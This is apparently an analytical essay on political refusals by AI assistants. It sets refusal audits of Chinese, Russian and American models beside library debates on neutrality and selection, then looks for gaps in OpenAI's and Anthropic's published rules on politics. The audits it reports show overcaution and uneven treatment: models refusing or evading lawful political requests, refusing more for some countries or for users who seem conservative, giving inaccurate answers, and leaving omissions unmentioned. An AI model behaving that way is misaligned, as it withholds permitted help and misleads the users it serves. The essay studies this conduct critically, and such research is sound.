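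In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked by the Chinese government. The refusal rates below are for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Origin | Refused |
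|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China, 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China, 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China, 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China, 2023 | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | US, 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. This suggests that training on already censored text isn't the only reason Chinese models refuse more. If it were, the language of the question should matter a great deal, since the censored text is in Chinese.

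The gap between the two groups was much narrower on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse or more timid. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before release. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, came out before the rules took effect. That timing may explain its openness, but so may its academic origins. Pan and Xu consider regulation a likely and important factor but say that their comparison cannot prove it. Still, a published legal requirement is far stronger evidence of intent than anything available for American models.

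Besides refusing some questions, the models answered others inaccurately. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes, but a user who had never heard of Liu would learn less from this answer than from an honest refusal.

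The difference persists in newer models. *Cross-National Audit*, an online update to research on state media's influence on language models, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the audit's prompts about various countries, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

### Error messages, stock replies and the model's own words

Like Chinese models, some models from other countries refuse more often when asked about politicians from their own country. Noels and colleagues analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. The replies covered the six official languages of the United Nations, and only 3.3% were refusals.

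The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A higher refusal rate for domestic politicians doesn't reveal the motive, because a filter that Google built to avoid political trouble at home could produce the same pattern as one built to protect a regime.

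The form of the refusals gives some idea of their source. Only Gemini and DeepSeek returned error messages. Canned refusals came from the two Russian models and, rarely, from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Both forms are signs of a filter. Every model also refused in its own words, and YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral did so most often.

Counting refusals alone can be misleading. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but it often omitted things that most other models mentioned. The evidence for these omissions is thin, because leaving out an accusation or achievement counted as an omission only if at least 80% of models mentioned it. For accusations and achievements connected with serious crimes, only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures met that standard.

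### The same war with the countries swapped

*Poli-Bias* swapped the roles of two countries in a conflict and found that a model can also refuse requests about one country but not the other. The scenarios are imaginary future attacks, such as the bombing of an apartment building. The models had to classify each attack under international law, rate its severity or defend one of the countries. Each model received 600 pairs of prompts about countries in real conflicts or disputes.

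| Model | Replies that refused outright | Pairs with only one version refused | Pairs with only one premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

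The last column counts pairs in which a model disputed the scenario for only one country, for instance by saying the events never happened.

GPT-OSS-20B refused about eight times in 1,200 replies, each time refusing just one version of a pair. These refusals are too few to matter much, but they show that a model that rarely refuses can still do so unevenly.

These figures show uneven treatment but not which side it favours. A model that refused to discuss a Ukrainian attack in one pair and a Russian attack in the next would score badly but favour neither country.

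### Requests to argue a controversial case

SpeechMap, a volunteer project that publishes all its data, asks models to write contentious political and moral speech. In 2025 it had about 65,000 responses from 34 models, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. A 2026 update put the total at 569,000 responses from 269 models. The models completed 63.6% of the requests, denied 28.3% and gave evasive answers to 7.4%.

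Labs' scores varied widely in the 2026 ranking. Mistral overtook xAI to take first place, while Anthropic came 20th with 39.3 out of 100. Models from the same company can differ as much as models from rival companies. xAI's Grok 4.20 completed 98.2% of requests when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it did not.

SpeechMap also found that an earlier version, Grok 4 Fast, completed only 77.9% of the requests in its non-reasoning mode. After xAI changed the system prompt and asked for a retest, the model completed 97.9%. The increase evidently came from a few lines of instructions, without retraining, which makes this a rare case in which outsiders learned what had caused some refusals.

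The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each that October. Refusals had fallen since a similar test in 2024. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral were the most open, and Alibaba's Qwen was the most restrictive. All except DeepSeek were more willing to set out arguments for a position than to write a social media post for it. Similarly, most models in the Oversight Board's test refused flyers more often than poems. Both patterns may arise because people can use posts and flyers directly in a campaign.

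The two projects seem to disagree about American companies. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) ranked GPT-5 second and Claude Sonnet 4 third out of eight. A few months later, SpeechMap ranked OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19 labs. But the think tank's ranking also counts published policies, transparency and support for media literacy, so a company can rank well for free speech even if its model refuses many requests.

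When the think tank's partners at Princeton asked for social media posts opposing a viewpoint, some models didn't refuse but wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. Neither ranking would reveal this. Most users would notice if they read the post before publishing it, but a program that searches replies for "I can't" would count the reply as a success.

### Whether refusals lean left or right

These audits provide much less evidence about left and right than about governments. SpeechMap gives each lab a single score across all requests, and The Future of Free Speech's main findings also combine the two sides, so neither shows which side's requests a model refuses more often.

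The best independent evidence on recent models comes from the persona tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. Three models refused opinion questions more often for users described as conservative, while most of the others showed little difference. The tests varied the description of the user but not which side's case the user wanted. The independent check of Claude found almost no unevenness, but it used only 36 mirrored pairs. The companies' own mirrored tests are larger, but the companies have an interest in the results.

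This evidence does not support the claim that AI assistants in general now refuse conservatives more often than liberals, or the reverse, though a few models may well do so. The leftward tilt that auditors have found in what answers include and omit is better established, but it is a separate problem, because a model could stop refusing altogether without becoming more balanced.

### How the design of an audit changes the rate

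Refusal rates from different audits are hard to compare, because the auditors asked for different things and counted different replies.

| Audit | What the model had to do | What counted as a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Repeat a Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals and error messages | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Noels and colleagues | Describe a politician | Any reply that a grader model judged a denial | 3.3% |
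| Pan and Xu | Answer questions on Chinese politics | Short replies containing a stock phrase, or no reply | 0% to 60% |
| SpeechMap | Write contentious speech | Denials, with evasions counted separately | 28.3% |
| Oversight Board | Criticise an authority | Any reply without the requested criticism | 14% and 34% |

Models generally refuse less often when they only have to repeat or describe something than when they have to argue or criticise. The task can also change which model looks most restrictive. Gemini 3 Flash never refused to criticise a leader, but it was among the models most reluctant to give an opinion. Llama 4 almost never refused to give an opinion, but it turned down 30% of requests to criticise restrictive governments.

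The choice of topics affects the overall refusal rate just as much. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of AI Watchman's English pages but 31% of those on topics sensitive in China. If the researchers had added 200 such topics instead of 20, DeepSeek's overall rate would have been several times higher with no change in its behaviour.

If a user asks for a flyer criticising the King of Thailand and gets a paragraph on the history of the monarchy, the Oversight Board would count the reply as a refusal because it contains no criticism. SpeechMap would probably classify it as evasive. An audit that searched for stock refusal phrases would find none and count the reply as an answer. Counting evasions as refusals would raise SpeechMap's overall refusal rate from 28.3% to 35.7%.

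Graders can also misclassify other answers as refusals. When Gemini was asked to describe Michael Collins, it only pointed out that two famous people have that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The grader that Noels and colleagues used counted this as a refusal.

Changing the grader can move a model's score by several points. When SpeechMap switched from GPT-4o to Grok 4.1 Fast, about 5% of its judgments changed. The overall completion rate hardly moved, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 34.9% to 29.0%, and a small Microsoft model's rose from 53.7% to 64.3%. xAI, which makes Grok, also has models in the ranking. SpeechMap chose the new grader for cost and accuracy, and published both sets of judgments so anyone can check for favouritism.

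Some auditors remove refusals. *Model Audit*, from the same project as *Cross-National Audit*, compares how favourably models describe China in Chinese and in English. The original method treated a refusal like any other reply, and the refusal usually lost to the substantive answer in the other language. The updated method drops every prompt that the model refused in either language. This makes the comparison of answers cleaner but leaves out the questions on which a model like DeepSeek is most restrictive.

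Auditors disagree on whether a refusal is a fault. The Oversight Board's researchers asked for a yes or no about each government and counted a balanced summary without a verdict as a refusal. Vetto, a company that tested assistants on Brazil's 2026 election with left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas, gave them credit for declining to take a side. An assistant that answers "Should I support this government?" with the arguments for and against would have a high refusal rate in the first audit and a good score in the second.

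## How librarians have argued about neutrality and withheld material

Librarians have argued since the 1930s about whether staying out of politics is fair. No library can hold every book, so every librarian withholds some material. People who dislike the choices often suspect a political motive.

### The Library Bill of Rights

The American Library Association adopted its first statement on intellectual freedom in 1939 and strengthened it in 1948, when anti-communist groups were pressing libraries to remove books. Until 1967, the statement protected books from removal for "partisan or doctrinal disapproval" only if they had "sound, factual authority". *The Library Bill of Rights in the 1960s* (Samek, 1996) describes how a Catholic librarian in Belleville, Illinois, used this condition to exclude a Protestant document.

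ALA dropped the factual standard in 1967. Under a later text of its *Library Bill of Rights*, libraries should provide material "presenting all points of view" on the issues of the day, and the protection covers all library materials. The change prevents librarians from passing off religious objections as factual ones, but it gives no guidance on books that are factually wrong. Baldwin, a critic whom Samek quotes, asked whether the old standard had some value. People who worry about false balance in AI assistants' answers are asking much the same question.

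### Selecting and censoring

In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), the library scholar Lester Asheim made the best-known attempt to distinguish a librarian's choices from a censor's. He imagined a reader who cannot borrow James Joyce's *Ulysses* because customs officers kept it out of the country, a local pressure group forced it off the shelves, or the librarian decided not to buy it. The reader goes without the book in all three cases, so Asheim asked why only the first two should count as censorship.

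Asheim rejected the easy ways of distinguishing selection from censorship. He argued that in many towns the library is the only real source of books, so a librarian's choices matter even though they cover only one building. Librarians also judge books by the same standards as censors, such as the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing and the likely effect on readers. These standards are subjective, and people tend to find a book more sincere and better written when they agree with it.

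Asheim thought selectors and censors differed in how they applied the standards. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and judges it as a whole, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and may seize on a few words or on the author's politics, nationality or private life. He wrote that censors who condemned novels for their language had let four-letter words outweigh five hundred pages.

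Asheim also criticized librarians who reject a book because they expect trouble. He considered this censorship even if nobody had complained, because the librarians had judged the book by their own "devotion to three square meals a day".

The distinction remains influential. In *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, Pinnell-Stevens calls Asheim's article the definitive statement on the subject and applies it to the internet. But the distinction depends on motives, and Asheim admitted that people misstate theirs and that others have to check their claims against their actions. For example, others can check whether a librarian who rejects a conservative book as too polemical also rejects equally polemical liberal ones.

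Some librarians have admitted to doing what Asheim condemned. In the late 1950s, the sociologist Marjorie Fiske interviewed 204 school and public librarians and administrators in California. Almost two-thirds of the librarians who chose books said they might not buy one because it or its author was controversial. Even among those committed to the freedom to read, 40% sometimes took controversy into account, particularly if they could find a more respectable reason for avoiding the book.

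### Foskett's creed

In 1962 the British librarian D. J. Foskett published a pamphlet called *The Creed of a Librarian: No Politics, No Religion, No Morals*. Despite the title, Foskett thought librarians should have strong private convictions, because without any they could hardly sympathise with a reader who had them. But at the enquiry desk, he argued, a librarian "ought virtually to vanish" and become the reader's alter ego, taking up each reader's cause in turn.

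For Foskett, neutrality means equal effort for every reader, so a librarian helps a socialist find the best case for socialism and then helps a conservative find the best case against it. Foskett also wanted librarians to seek the truth and choose good books, so this neutrality did not extend to their quality. In *Librarians and ethical neutrality*, McMenemy (2007) revisited Foskett's creed and asked whether librarians could still be neutral in every encounter, given the misinformation on the internet.

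### Berninghausen and the activists

By the late 1960s, many younger librarians in the United States wanted the American Library Association (ALA) to take positions on war, racism and inequality. In 1969 they gained a permanent group within the association, the Social Responsibilities Round Table. David Berninghausen, who directed Minnesota's library school and had chaired ALA's Intellectual Freedom Committee, attacked the movement in *Library Journal* in October 1972.

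According to Samek, Berninghausen argued that impartiality on matters outside librarianship was the profession's central principle. In his view, an association that took sides on such matters would end up deciding which books libraries should include and which they should ban. He also warned that ALA could lose its tax exemption.

*Library Journal* printed replies to Berninghausen in 1973. Patricia Schuman, a librarian at Brooklyn College, accused him of treating intellectual freedom as the profession's guiding ethic and then declaring every other ethic incompatible with it. E. J. Josey, a Black librarian who had grown up in the South, wrote that he had already experienced "this kind of intellectual freedom" and that it was hostile to his freedom as a human being. Clara Jones, director of the Detroit Public Library, called the Library Bill of Rights "the civil rights document of the profession".

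The activists had a good answer to the charge of censorship. Schuman asked where Berninghausen had been when libraries were not buying the publications of protest movements. The Round Table had compiled *Alternatives in Print*, a directory of small and radical publishers, to help librarians add those publishers' works to their collections, and it never asked them to throw out mainstream ones. A library with a fixed budget has to give something up to add these works, but buying one fewer book from a large publisher is very different from banning that book.

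Berninghausen's critics had a weaker answer to his other objection, that ALA should not take positions on subjects such as the Vietnam War. Robert Wedgeworth, ALA's executive director, replied that library issues are harder to separate from other issues than Berninghausen implied. He was right, but his reply gave an association no way to decide which issues to leave alone. Rosemary Du Mont, writing in *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information*, a journal issue edited by Hauptman (1991), observed that the movement never settled which social problems a library should address or how to rank them.

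Samek, who sympathises with the activists, thinks Berninghausen won largely because librarians feared the financial and legal consequences of taking sides. Berninghausen's reputation survived the quarrel, since ALA published his essays as *The Flight from Reason* in 1975, according to LHRT News (2026).

### The case against neutrality

The critics' best argument is that librarians can neglect a group without being prejudiced against it. Librarians mostly choose from the books that large publishers print, major journals review and existing readers request. If those publishers, reviewers and readers have neglected a group, a librarian who follows the usual procedure will neglect it too. The collection looks neutral because nobody decided to exclude anything, but it gives the most shelf space to those who already had the most influence. The Round Table accused the profession of favouring groups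 with "the largest and most conservatively respectable power base".

The library historian Wayne Wiegand cites research showing that gay and lesbian families were much less likely than heterosexual couples to find library material that helped them. In *Neutrality and Theological Libraries*, a discussion among five theological librarians, one panellist argues that white Christian men designed many library classification systems for people like themselves, so even a book that the library owns may be hard to find.

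Szydlowski (2022) argues in *Intellectual Freedom and Social Justice, Together Again* that ALA took a controversial political position in the early Cold War when it defended free reading as a patriotic alternative to fascism and communism. Berninghausen himself told a 1952 conference that the American library in Berlin was "our answer to Russian propaganda". This is good evidence that the profession's commitment to intellectual freedom began as a political choice. It doesn't show that librarians applied the commitment unevenly, since people can adopt a rule for political reasons and still apply it fairly.

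Conservatives also argue that biased reviewing keeps their books out of libraries. The columnist Cal Thomas complained in 1983 that major reviewers ignored conservative religious publishers, whose books then failed to reach library shelves despite large sales. Anyone who accepts that this can happen to radical books should accept that it can happen to conservative ones too.

### The case for neutrality

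Defenders of neutrality usually describe it as a duty to readers. A librarian's job is to help people find what they are looking for, and readers who suspect the librarian of steering them will stop asking. One of the theological librarians recites the Nicene Creed every week but would be appalled if anyone removed the works of Arius, whose teachings the church condemned as heresy. His collection can still serve readers who reject his beliefs.

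The second argument is that a library does not endorse a book by owning it. *Comment on “Seven Theses Against Viewpoint Diversity”*, a reply to an article from autumn 2025, makes this point about academic libraries and quotes the librarian Michael Dudley, who compares neutrality to the separation of church and state because it guarantees "freedom from one particular way of thinking". According to a note at the end, the essay's seven formal arguments came from Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini.

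Much of the disagreement comes from using "neutrality" to mean several things. In The Scholarly Kitchen in 2022, the librarian Rick Anderson said the first question should be "neutral about what?" Libraries openly favour literacy and oppose racism, but they shouldn't favour a political candidate. They can favour one without saying so by buying only books that praise that candidate. Anderson's hardest cases are disputes over definitions. A library can oppose child abuse and still hold books for and against smacking, because its readers disagree about whether smacking is abuse.

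Anderson recommends John Wenzler's essay *Neutrality and Its Discontents* (2019) for a more rigorous treatment. Stephen Macdonald and Briony Birdi compared published arguments with interviews of library professionals in *The concept of neutrality* (2020), and found the professionals more ambivalent than the polarised literature suggests.

Critics of neutrality are right that no collection is neutral in its effects. But a librarian who tries to correct an imbalance has to decide which groups are missing, and the next librarian may have different politics. The defenders' standard, that readers with opposing views should get the same help, is more modest and easier to check.

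### Hauptman's bomb test

In 1976 Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested how far librarians would take their duty to the reader. According to *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (Rootes, 2003), he visited six public and seven academic libraries, trying to look like a person of questionable character. After checking that he was speaking to the reference librarian, he asked for information on making a small explosive, in particular the chemical properties of cordite. He then asked whether it could blow up a suburban house.

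In *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts*, Holt (2003) reports that librarians gave Hauptman relatively unquestioning, if sometimes ineffective, help. Hauptman concluded that a librarian's responsibility for the community's safety outweighs the reader's right to information.

Thirteen visits by one person can't show how librarians in general behave. Hauptman also had no respectable-looking partner making the same request, so if some librarians had refused, he could not have told whether they objected to the request or to him. Still, the result suggests that some librarians acted on Foskett's ideal, apparently putting the reader's request ahead of their own misgivings.

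AI companies have generally agreed with Hauptman that requests for help making bombs should be refused. That is reasonable, because an assistant can explain a procedure step by step to someone who would have struggled with a chemistry textbook. But a model that refuses these requests can also start refusing harmless ones, while a librarian who turned Hauptman away would be unlikely to refuse the next reader's question about photo ID.

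### Counting books about abortion

Other researchers have counted what libraries own. For *Potential Collection Development Bias* (1995), Dave Harmeyer chose eight books about abortion and had ten judges, five active or known on each side of the debate, place them on a scale from very pro-life to very pro-choice. They rated three as pro-life, four as pro-choice and one as neutral. In November 1992, he checked OCLC, a shared catalogue used by 460 of California's roughly 1,029 academic and public libraries and branches, to see which libraries reported owning each book.

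Harmeyer reported that academic and public libraries were three times as likely to hold pro-choice books as pro-life ones. Religious colleges and seminaries leaned toward pro-life books but seemed more balanced. Because the study included more pro-choice titles than pro-life ones, averages per title give a fairer comparison.

| Libraries | Pro-life holdings (3 titles) | Pro-choice holdings (4 titles) | Average per pro-life title | Average per pro-choice title |
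|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and public | 126 | 403 | 42 | 101 |
| Religious | 22 | 15 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

By this measure, the academic and public libraries favoured the pro-choice books by 2.4 to 1 instead of 3.2 to 1, and the religious libraries favoured the pro-life books by about 2 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. The religious libraries therefore look only slightly more balanced than the others, whereas Harmeyer found them much more balanced. They had only 37 holdings between them, so any ratio for these libraries is rough.

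The journal printed three replies alongside the study, under the title *Commentaries on Collection Bias*. Pankake, Wittenborg and Carpenter all doubted that the numbers showed prejudice. Marcia Pankake pointed out that only four of the eight books appeared in *Book Review Digest* within two years of publication, so many librarians may never have heard of the others. She also argued that one thorough book can cover as much as several narrow ones, so a balanced collection needn't have equal numbers.

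Karin Wittenborg noted that all three pro-life books were at the extreme end of the scale, while two of the four pro-choice books were more moderate. One of the pro-life books, *Closed: 99 Ways to Stop Abortion*, was a campaign manual, which a university librarian might pass over whichever side it came from. Wittenborg also found just over 600 catalogue records under "pro-life movement" and just under 200 under "pro-choice movement", so libraries may have owned plenty of pro-life books that Harmeyer didn't count. However, a subject heading describes a book's topic, and some of those 600 records were probably for books that attacked the movement.

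Eric Carpenter rejected equal numbers as a standard but conceded that libraries often underrepresent conservative views. He advised librarians to check that they had books by Rush Limbaugh and Phyllis Schlafly as well as by their liberal opponents. His concession is more convincing than the ratio because he was a critic of the study. Like refusal rates, the holdings show a difference between the sides but not whether librarians, reviewers or readers caused it.

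### School libraries

Newer studies of American schools have found something similar. For *Are Public School Libraries Accomplishing Their Mission?*, a report for the libertarian Cato Institute, McCluskey (2023) sampled 200 districts and tried to search the library catalogues of one middle school and one high school in each for a small set of books about race and American history. Among schools with searchable catalogues, 133 had liberal titles and no conservative ones, 16 had only conservative ones, and about half had none of the books.

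*Stamped: Racism, Antiracism, and You* was available to 135 schools, while *Woke Racism*, which McCluskey treats as its counterpart, was available to one. That comparison exaggerates the political gap, because *Stamped* adapts an earlier book for teenagers and *Woke Racism* is for adults. A school librarian with no political views would probably buy more copies of *Stamped*.

In a much larger study, Kirsten Slungaard Mumma of Columbia University searched school library catalogues in spring 2022 for hundreds of titles, including bestsellers, award winners and books on disputed subjects, as she explained for Brookings. The study covered more than 6,600 school libraries, and those in conservative areas were less likely to have books on subjects such as racism, abortion and LGBTQ issues, Education Week (2023) reported. The Cato Institute says the results show that school libraries tend to reflect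 local politics, with a possible lean to the left overall.

When a library's collection matches local politics, librarians may be buying what families want, or they may be avoiding complaints, which Asheim would have called censorship. In either case, a student who disagrees with most of the neighbours has trouble finding books.

### What companies could borrow from libraries

Companies that make AI assistants could apply Asheim's test to their own rules. A filter that blocks an essay on the history of lynching because it contains a slur rejects the whole because of a few words, as the censors Asheim described did. A company that stops its assistant from giving voting deadlines because it often gets them wrong is judging quality, which is closer to selection. If the company blocks the same questions only because it fears an angry headline, Asheim would call that censorship, even if the block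 covers both parties.

Libraries can also show what a written policy needs. ALA advises school libraries to set criteria for choosing books, including "differing viewpoints on controversial issues", and to state who makes the final decision. McCluskey cites a 2021 study of 99 districts in which researchers could find no selection policy online for 19. Of the policies they found, 73% specified who was responsible for choosing books and only 39% covered controversial material. When a policy has such gaps, staff have to improvise once a dispute begins, and outsiders have no standard to hold them to. AI companies' written rules can have similar gaps.

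Many libraries also have a procedure, usually called reconsideration, for people who object to a book. With an equivalent for AI assistants, a user who was refused an essay supporting photo ID could ask a person to review the refusal. The reviewer could request an essay opposing photo ID, compare the two replies and tell the user which rule or filter was responsible. The reviewer's findings would be much better evidence of the cause than the model's own explanation.

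In its *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026), ALA says that when an automated system makes a decision that affects a library user, the user has a right to know why and staff should have the authority to override it. ALA also wants libraries to check AI search and recommendation features for signs that they make some viewpoints less visible. Libraries should repeat the check on a schedule and after any major change by the supplier, and AI assistants need to be checked repeatedly in the same way.

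Referral is the easiest library practice for AI assistants to copy. A librarian who doesn't have a book can order it from another library or direct the reader to somewhere that has it. Gemini made a poor sort of referral when it told people to try Google Search, because it left them to find sources themselves. An assistant that won't recommend a candidate could link to the official ballot guide and to every candidate's website. If it won't write an essay arguing for photo ID, it could name two or three of the best published ones, as long as it does the same for the other side.

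### Where the comparison fails

Librarians argue that owning a book does not mean endorsing it. This argument works because the author's name is on the cover. A reader who dislikes *Stamped* blames its authors, and can find their opponents' books on another shelf. An assistant writes the cases for and against photo ID in the same voice, so readers can more easily take either one as the company's opinion. This matters little when the user asks for one side, but much more when the user asks an open question, because the assistant then chooses the arguments and how much space each one gets. Quoting named advocates would make an assistant more like a library, though it would still choose the quotations.

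Librarians can also point out that they reject most books for lack of money and space, so leaving one out is weak evidence of what they think of it. An assistant that has just written an essay against photo ID could write one in favour with little extra computation. Limited space can excuse omissions in a 30-word answer, but it can't explain why an assistant wrote an essay for one side and refused to write one for the other.

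McCluskey suggests that bias in buying books might be worse than bias in removing them, because readers rarely notice a book that a library never bought. A user who gets a refusal from an AI assistant notices it immediately and can post it online, so one bad refusal may damage a company's reputation more than hundreds of missing books damage a library's. An omission from an assistant's answer is more like the missing book, because it is harder to notice.

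Outsiders can check a library more easily than an AI assistant. McCluskey could search the catalogues for 85% of the schools in his sample, and anyone who repeated the search that week would have found much the same books. There is no catalogue of what an assistant will say, so auditors have to send it requests and estimate how it would respond to others.

Foskett's ideal, that the librarian should become the reader's alter ego, is also risky for software. Foskett's librarian starts from what the reader has asked for, and would find liberal arguments for a conservative who requested them. GPT-3.5 responded according to who the user seemed to be, and was less likely to give those arguments to users who seemed conservative.

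A reader who can't get a book from one librarian can try another in the next town, who may have different views and a different budget, but an AI company's rule applies to all its users at once. In 1953 Asheim worried about towns where the library was the only real source of books, because a book rejected there was effectively banned. People who use a single assistant for most of their questions are in a similar position, although they can switch to a rival in a few seconds if they realise something is missing.

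## How companies' written rules handle political topics, and how to audit them for gaps

An AI company's rules apply to all its users, so a gap in them can affect all of them too. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed rules on politics, and the two sets mostly agree. Under both, an assistant should be balanced by default, argue one side when a user asks, and not volunteer opinions. But neither set settles how to handle every common political request. Without clear guidance, the model's responses may favour one side even though nobody wrote a partisan rule.

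### What OpenAI tells its models

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. The October 2025 version of the spec nearly reverses this. In one of its examples, a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", and the model should make the case for taxes. Replying "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" counts as a violation.

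The main change came in February 2025, when OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that models should be willing to explore any topic from any perspective, a principle it calls intellectual freedom. OpenAI wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits" for discussion, although a model should still refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

The three February rules that matter most for politics are that the model should assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and treat no topic as off limits. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz, 2025) lists the rules with their ranks, and these three still had those ranks in October. A user or developer can override the first two only with an explicit instruction. The third is a guideline, which hints in the context can also override, as OpenAI explained in March 2026.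 A model in a homework app for young children might therefore avoid discussing abortion without being told to.

In the February and April 2025 versions of its rules, OpenAI wrote that some harmful instructions required "refusal or extra caution". By October, it had changed this to "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion answers as far as the model safely can, which is usually more helpful than a refusal. But if the model doesn't mention what it left out, the user gets a partial refusal that is harder to notice.

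OpenAI allows its model to refuse requests that fall under its content restrictions, for instance when a user reveals an intention to break the law, but not to avoid a subject only because it is controversial. Both rules are probably still in the August 2026 revision.

### What the other companies publish

Anthropic set out a list of ideal behaviours for Claude in November 2025 and put them into the published system prompt for Claude.ai. One is that Claude should be able to pass an Ideological Turing Test, meaning it can describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

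| Situation | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An open question about politics | Describe significant views fairly, with the strongest arguments for each | Give balanced information, with several perspectives where there is no consensus |
| A request for one side's case | Generally write it | Write the best case for "most viewpoints" |
| A question with a clear answer | Answer plainly, without false neutrality | Be accurate and comprehensive |
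| A controversial subject | Never avoid it for that reason alone | Engage respectfully with a range of perspectives |
| Customers who build on the model | May choose a political viewpoint | May set their own values, within the usage policy |

Anthropic has also trained its models since early 2024 on short statements of character, some of which are hard to reconcile with the list. One is a commitment not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. A persuasive essay on photo ID might change somebody's mind, so whether Claude writes one on request depends on how the model interprets "unduly". Anthropic calls the training experimental and regularly revises the statements.

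In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic goes further than the list in explaining when Claude should hold back. It asks Claude to be reticent where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The distinction is useful, but people also disagree about which disputes belong in which group.

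The other large American companies have published less about politics. xAI has released Grok's system prompts since May 2025. That July, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI removed an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The Oversight Board reports that xAI also says it aims to "maximize" user control, and that Google has not announced efforts comparable to Anthropic's training for even-handedness. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to articulate both sides of contentious issues. Users cannot learn from any of these statements when a refusal would be justified.

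### How a rulebook can leave things out

A rulebook can be even-handed in every sentence and still give the model more guidance on one side's requests than on the other's, most obviously through its examples. The October 2025 Model Spec has 13 examples under its principles on objectivity and on arguing for one side. They don't lean consistently left or right. The model defends taxes in one and, on a developer's instruction, attacks affirmative action in another. But none has a counterpart with the politics reversed.

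In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The model is supposed to write it while noting that his regime killed millions. OpenAI gives no matching example for a right-wing dictator such as Francisco Franco. A model would probably comply there too, but it would have to decide how prominent to make the caveat, and users who compared the two essays would notice a difference.

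The examples of lecturing are more lopsided. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the reply that OpenAI marks as wrong urges the user to amplify underrepresented voices and support social justice. No example under these principles shows the model lecturing from the right, for instance by answering a question about a Pride parade with a lecture on traditional families. OpenAI may have chosen mistakes its models were making, which would be sensible, since most tests have found that models lean left. But a model could learn from these examples to avoid only progressive lectures, rather than political lectures in general.

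OpenAI uses a mirrored pair elsewhere in the document. Two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem, and the model must give both the same score. The rule behind this example forbids the model from discriminating by demographic details or protected traits when it helps people make decisions. The model should also apply the same standards "across similar situations", which could cover politics. But OpenAI doesn't include an example in which a Republican and a Democrat make equivalent requests.

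Vague terms also leave gaps. OpenAI tells the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but these two criteria can conflict. Millions of Americans believe that fraud decided the 2020 election, although the evidence is against it. A model would give that claim much more space if it went by acceptance than if it went by evidence.

OpenAI also wants the model to take no stance on most moral questions, but to state clearly that "fundamental human rights violations" are wrong. Its examples are genocide and slavery, which nearly everyone agrees are wrong. But many opponents of abortion also consider it a violation of the right to life, and many supporters of legal abortion consider a ban a violation of women's rights. OpenAI presumably wants the model to stay neutral between them, but the rule includes no test for which claims about rights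 are beyond dispute.

Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, yet its own list of sensitive topics includes "abortion rights" and "social justice", which are the terms supporters use. It also says Claude should defend "most" viewpoints on request, but doesn't say which ones are excluded.

Some rules forbid a harm only when it targets certain groups. OpenAI forbids hateful content about protected groups, usually defined by traits such as race, religion or gender identity. Gun owners and police officers are not usually among them. OpenAI also has a more general policy against abuse, but a user can override it, for example by asking for a roast. A model following these rules would refuse to write a vicious joke about transgender people but might write one about gun owners. There are good reasons to give extra protection to people who are often attacked for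 who they are. But the two groups tend to vote differently, so the difference in treatment can look partisan to someone who sees only the two replies.

Other gaps appear when an auditor compares two rules. If a developer tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model must mention that it can't answer in miles. OpenAI's reason is that silence would mislead the user. But if a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, the model may give that opinion as its own without mentioning the instruction, so the user isn't told that opposing arguments were left out.

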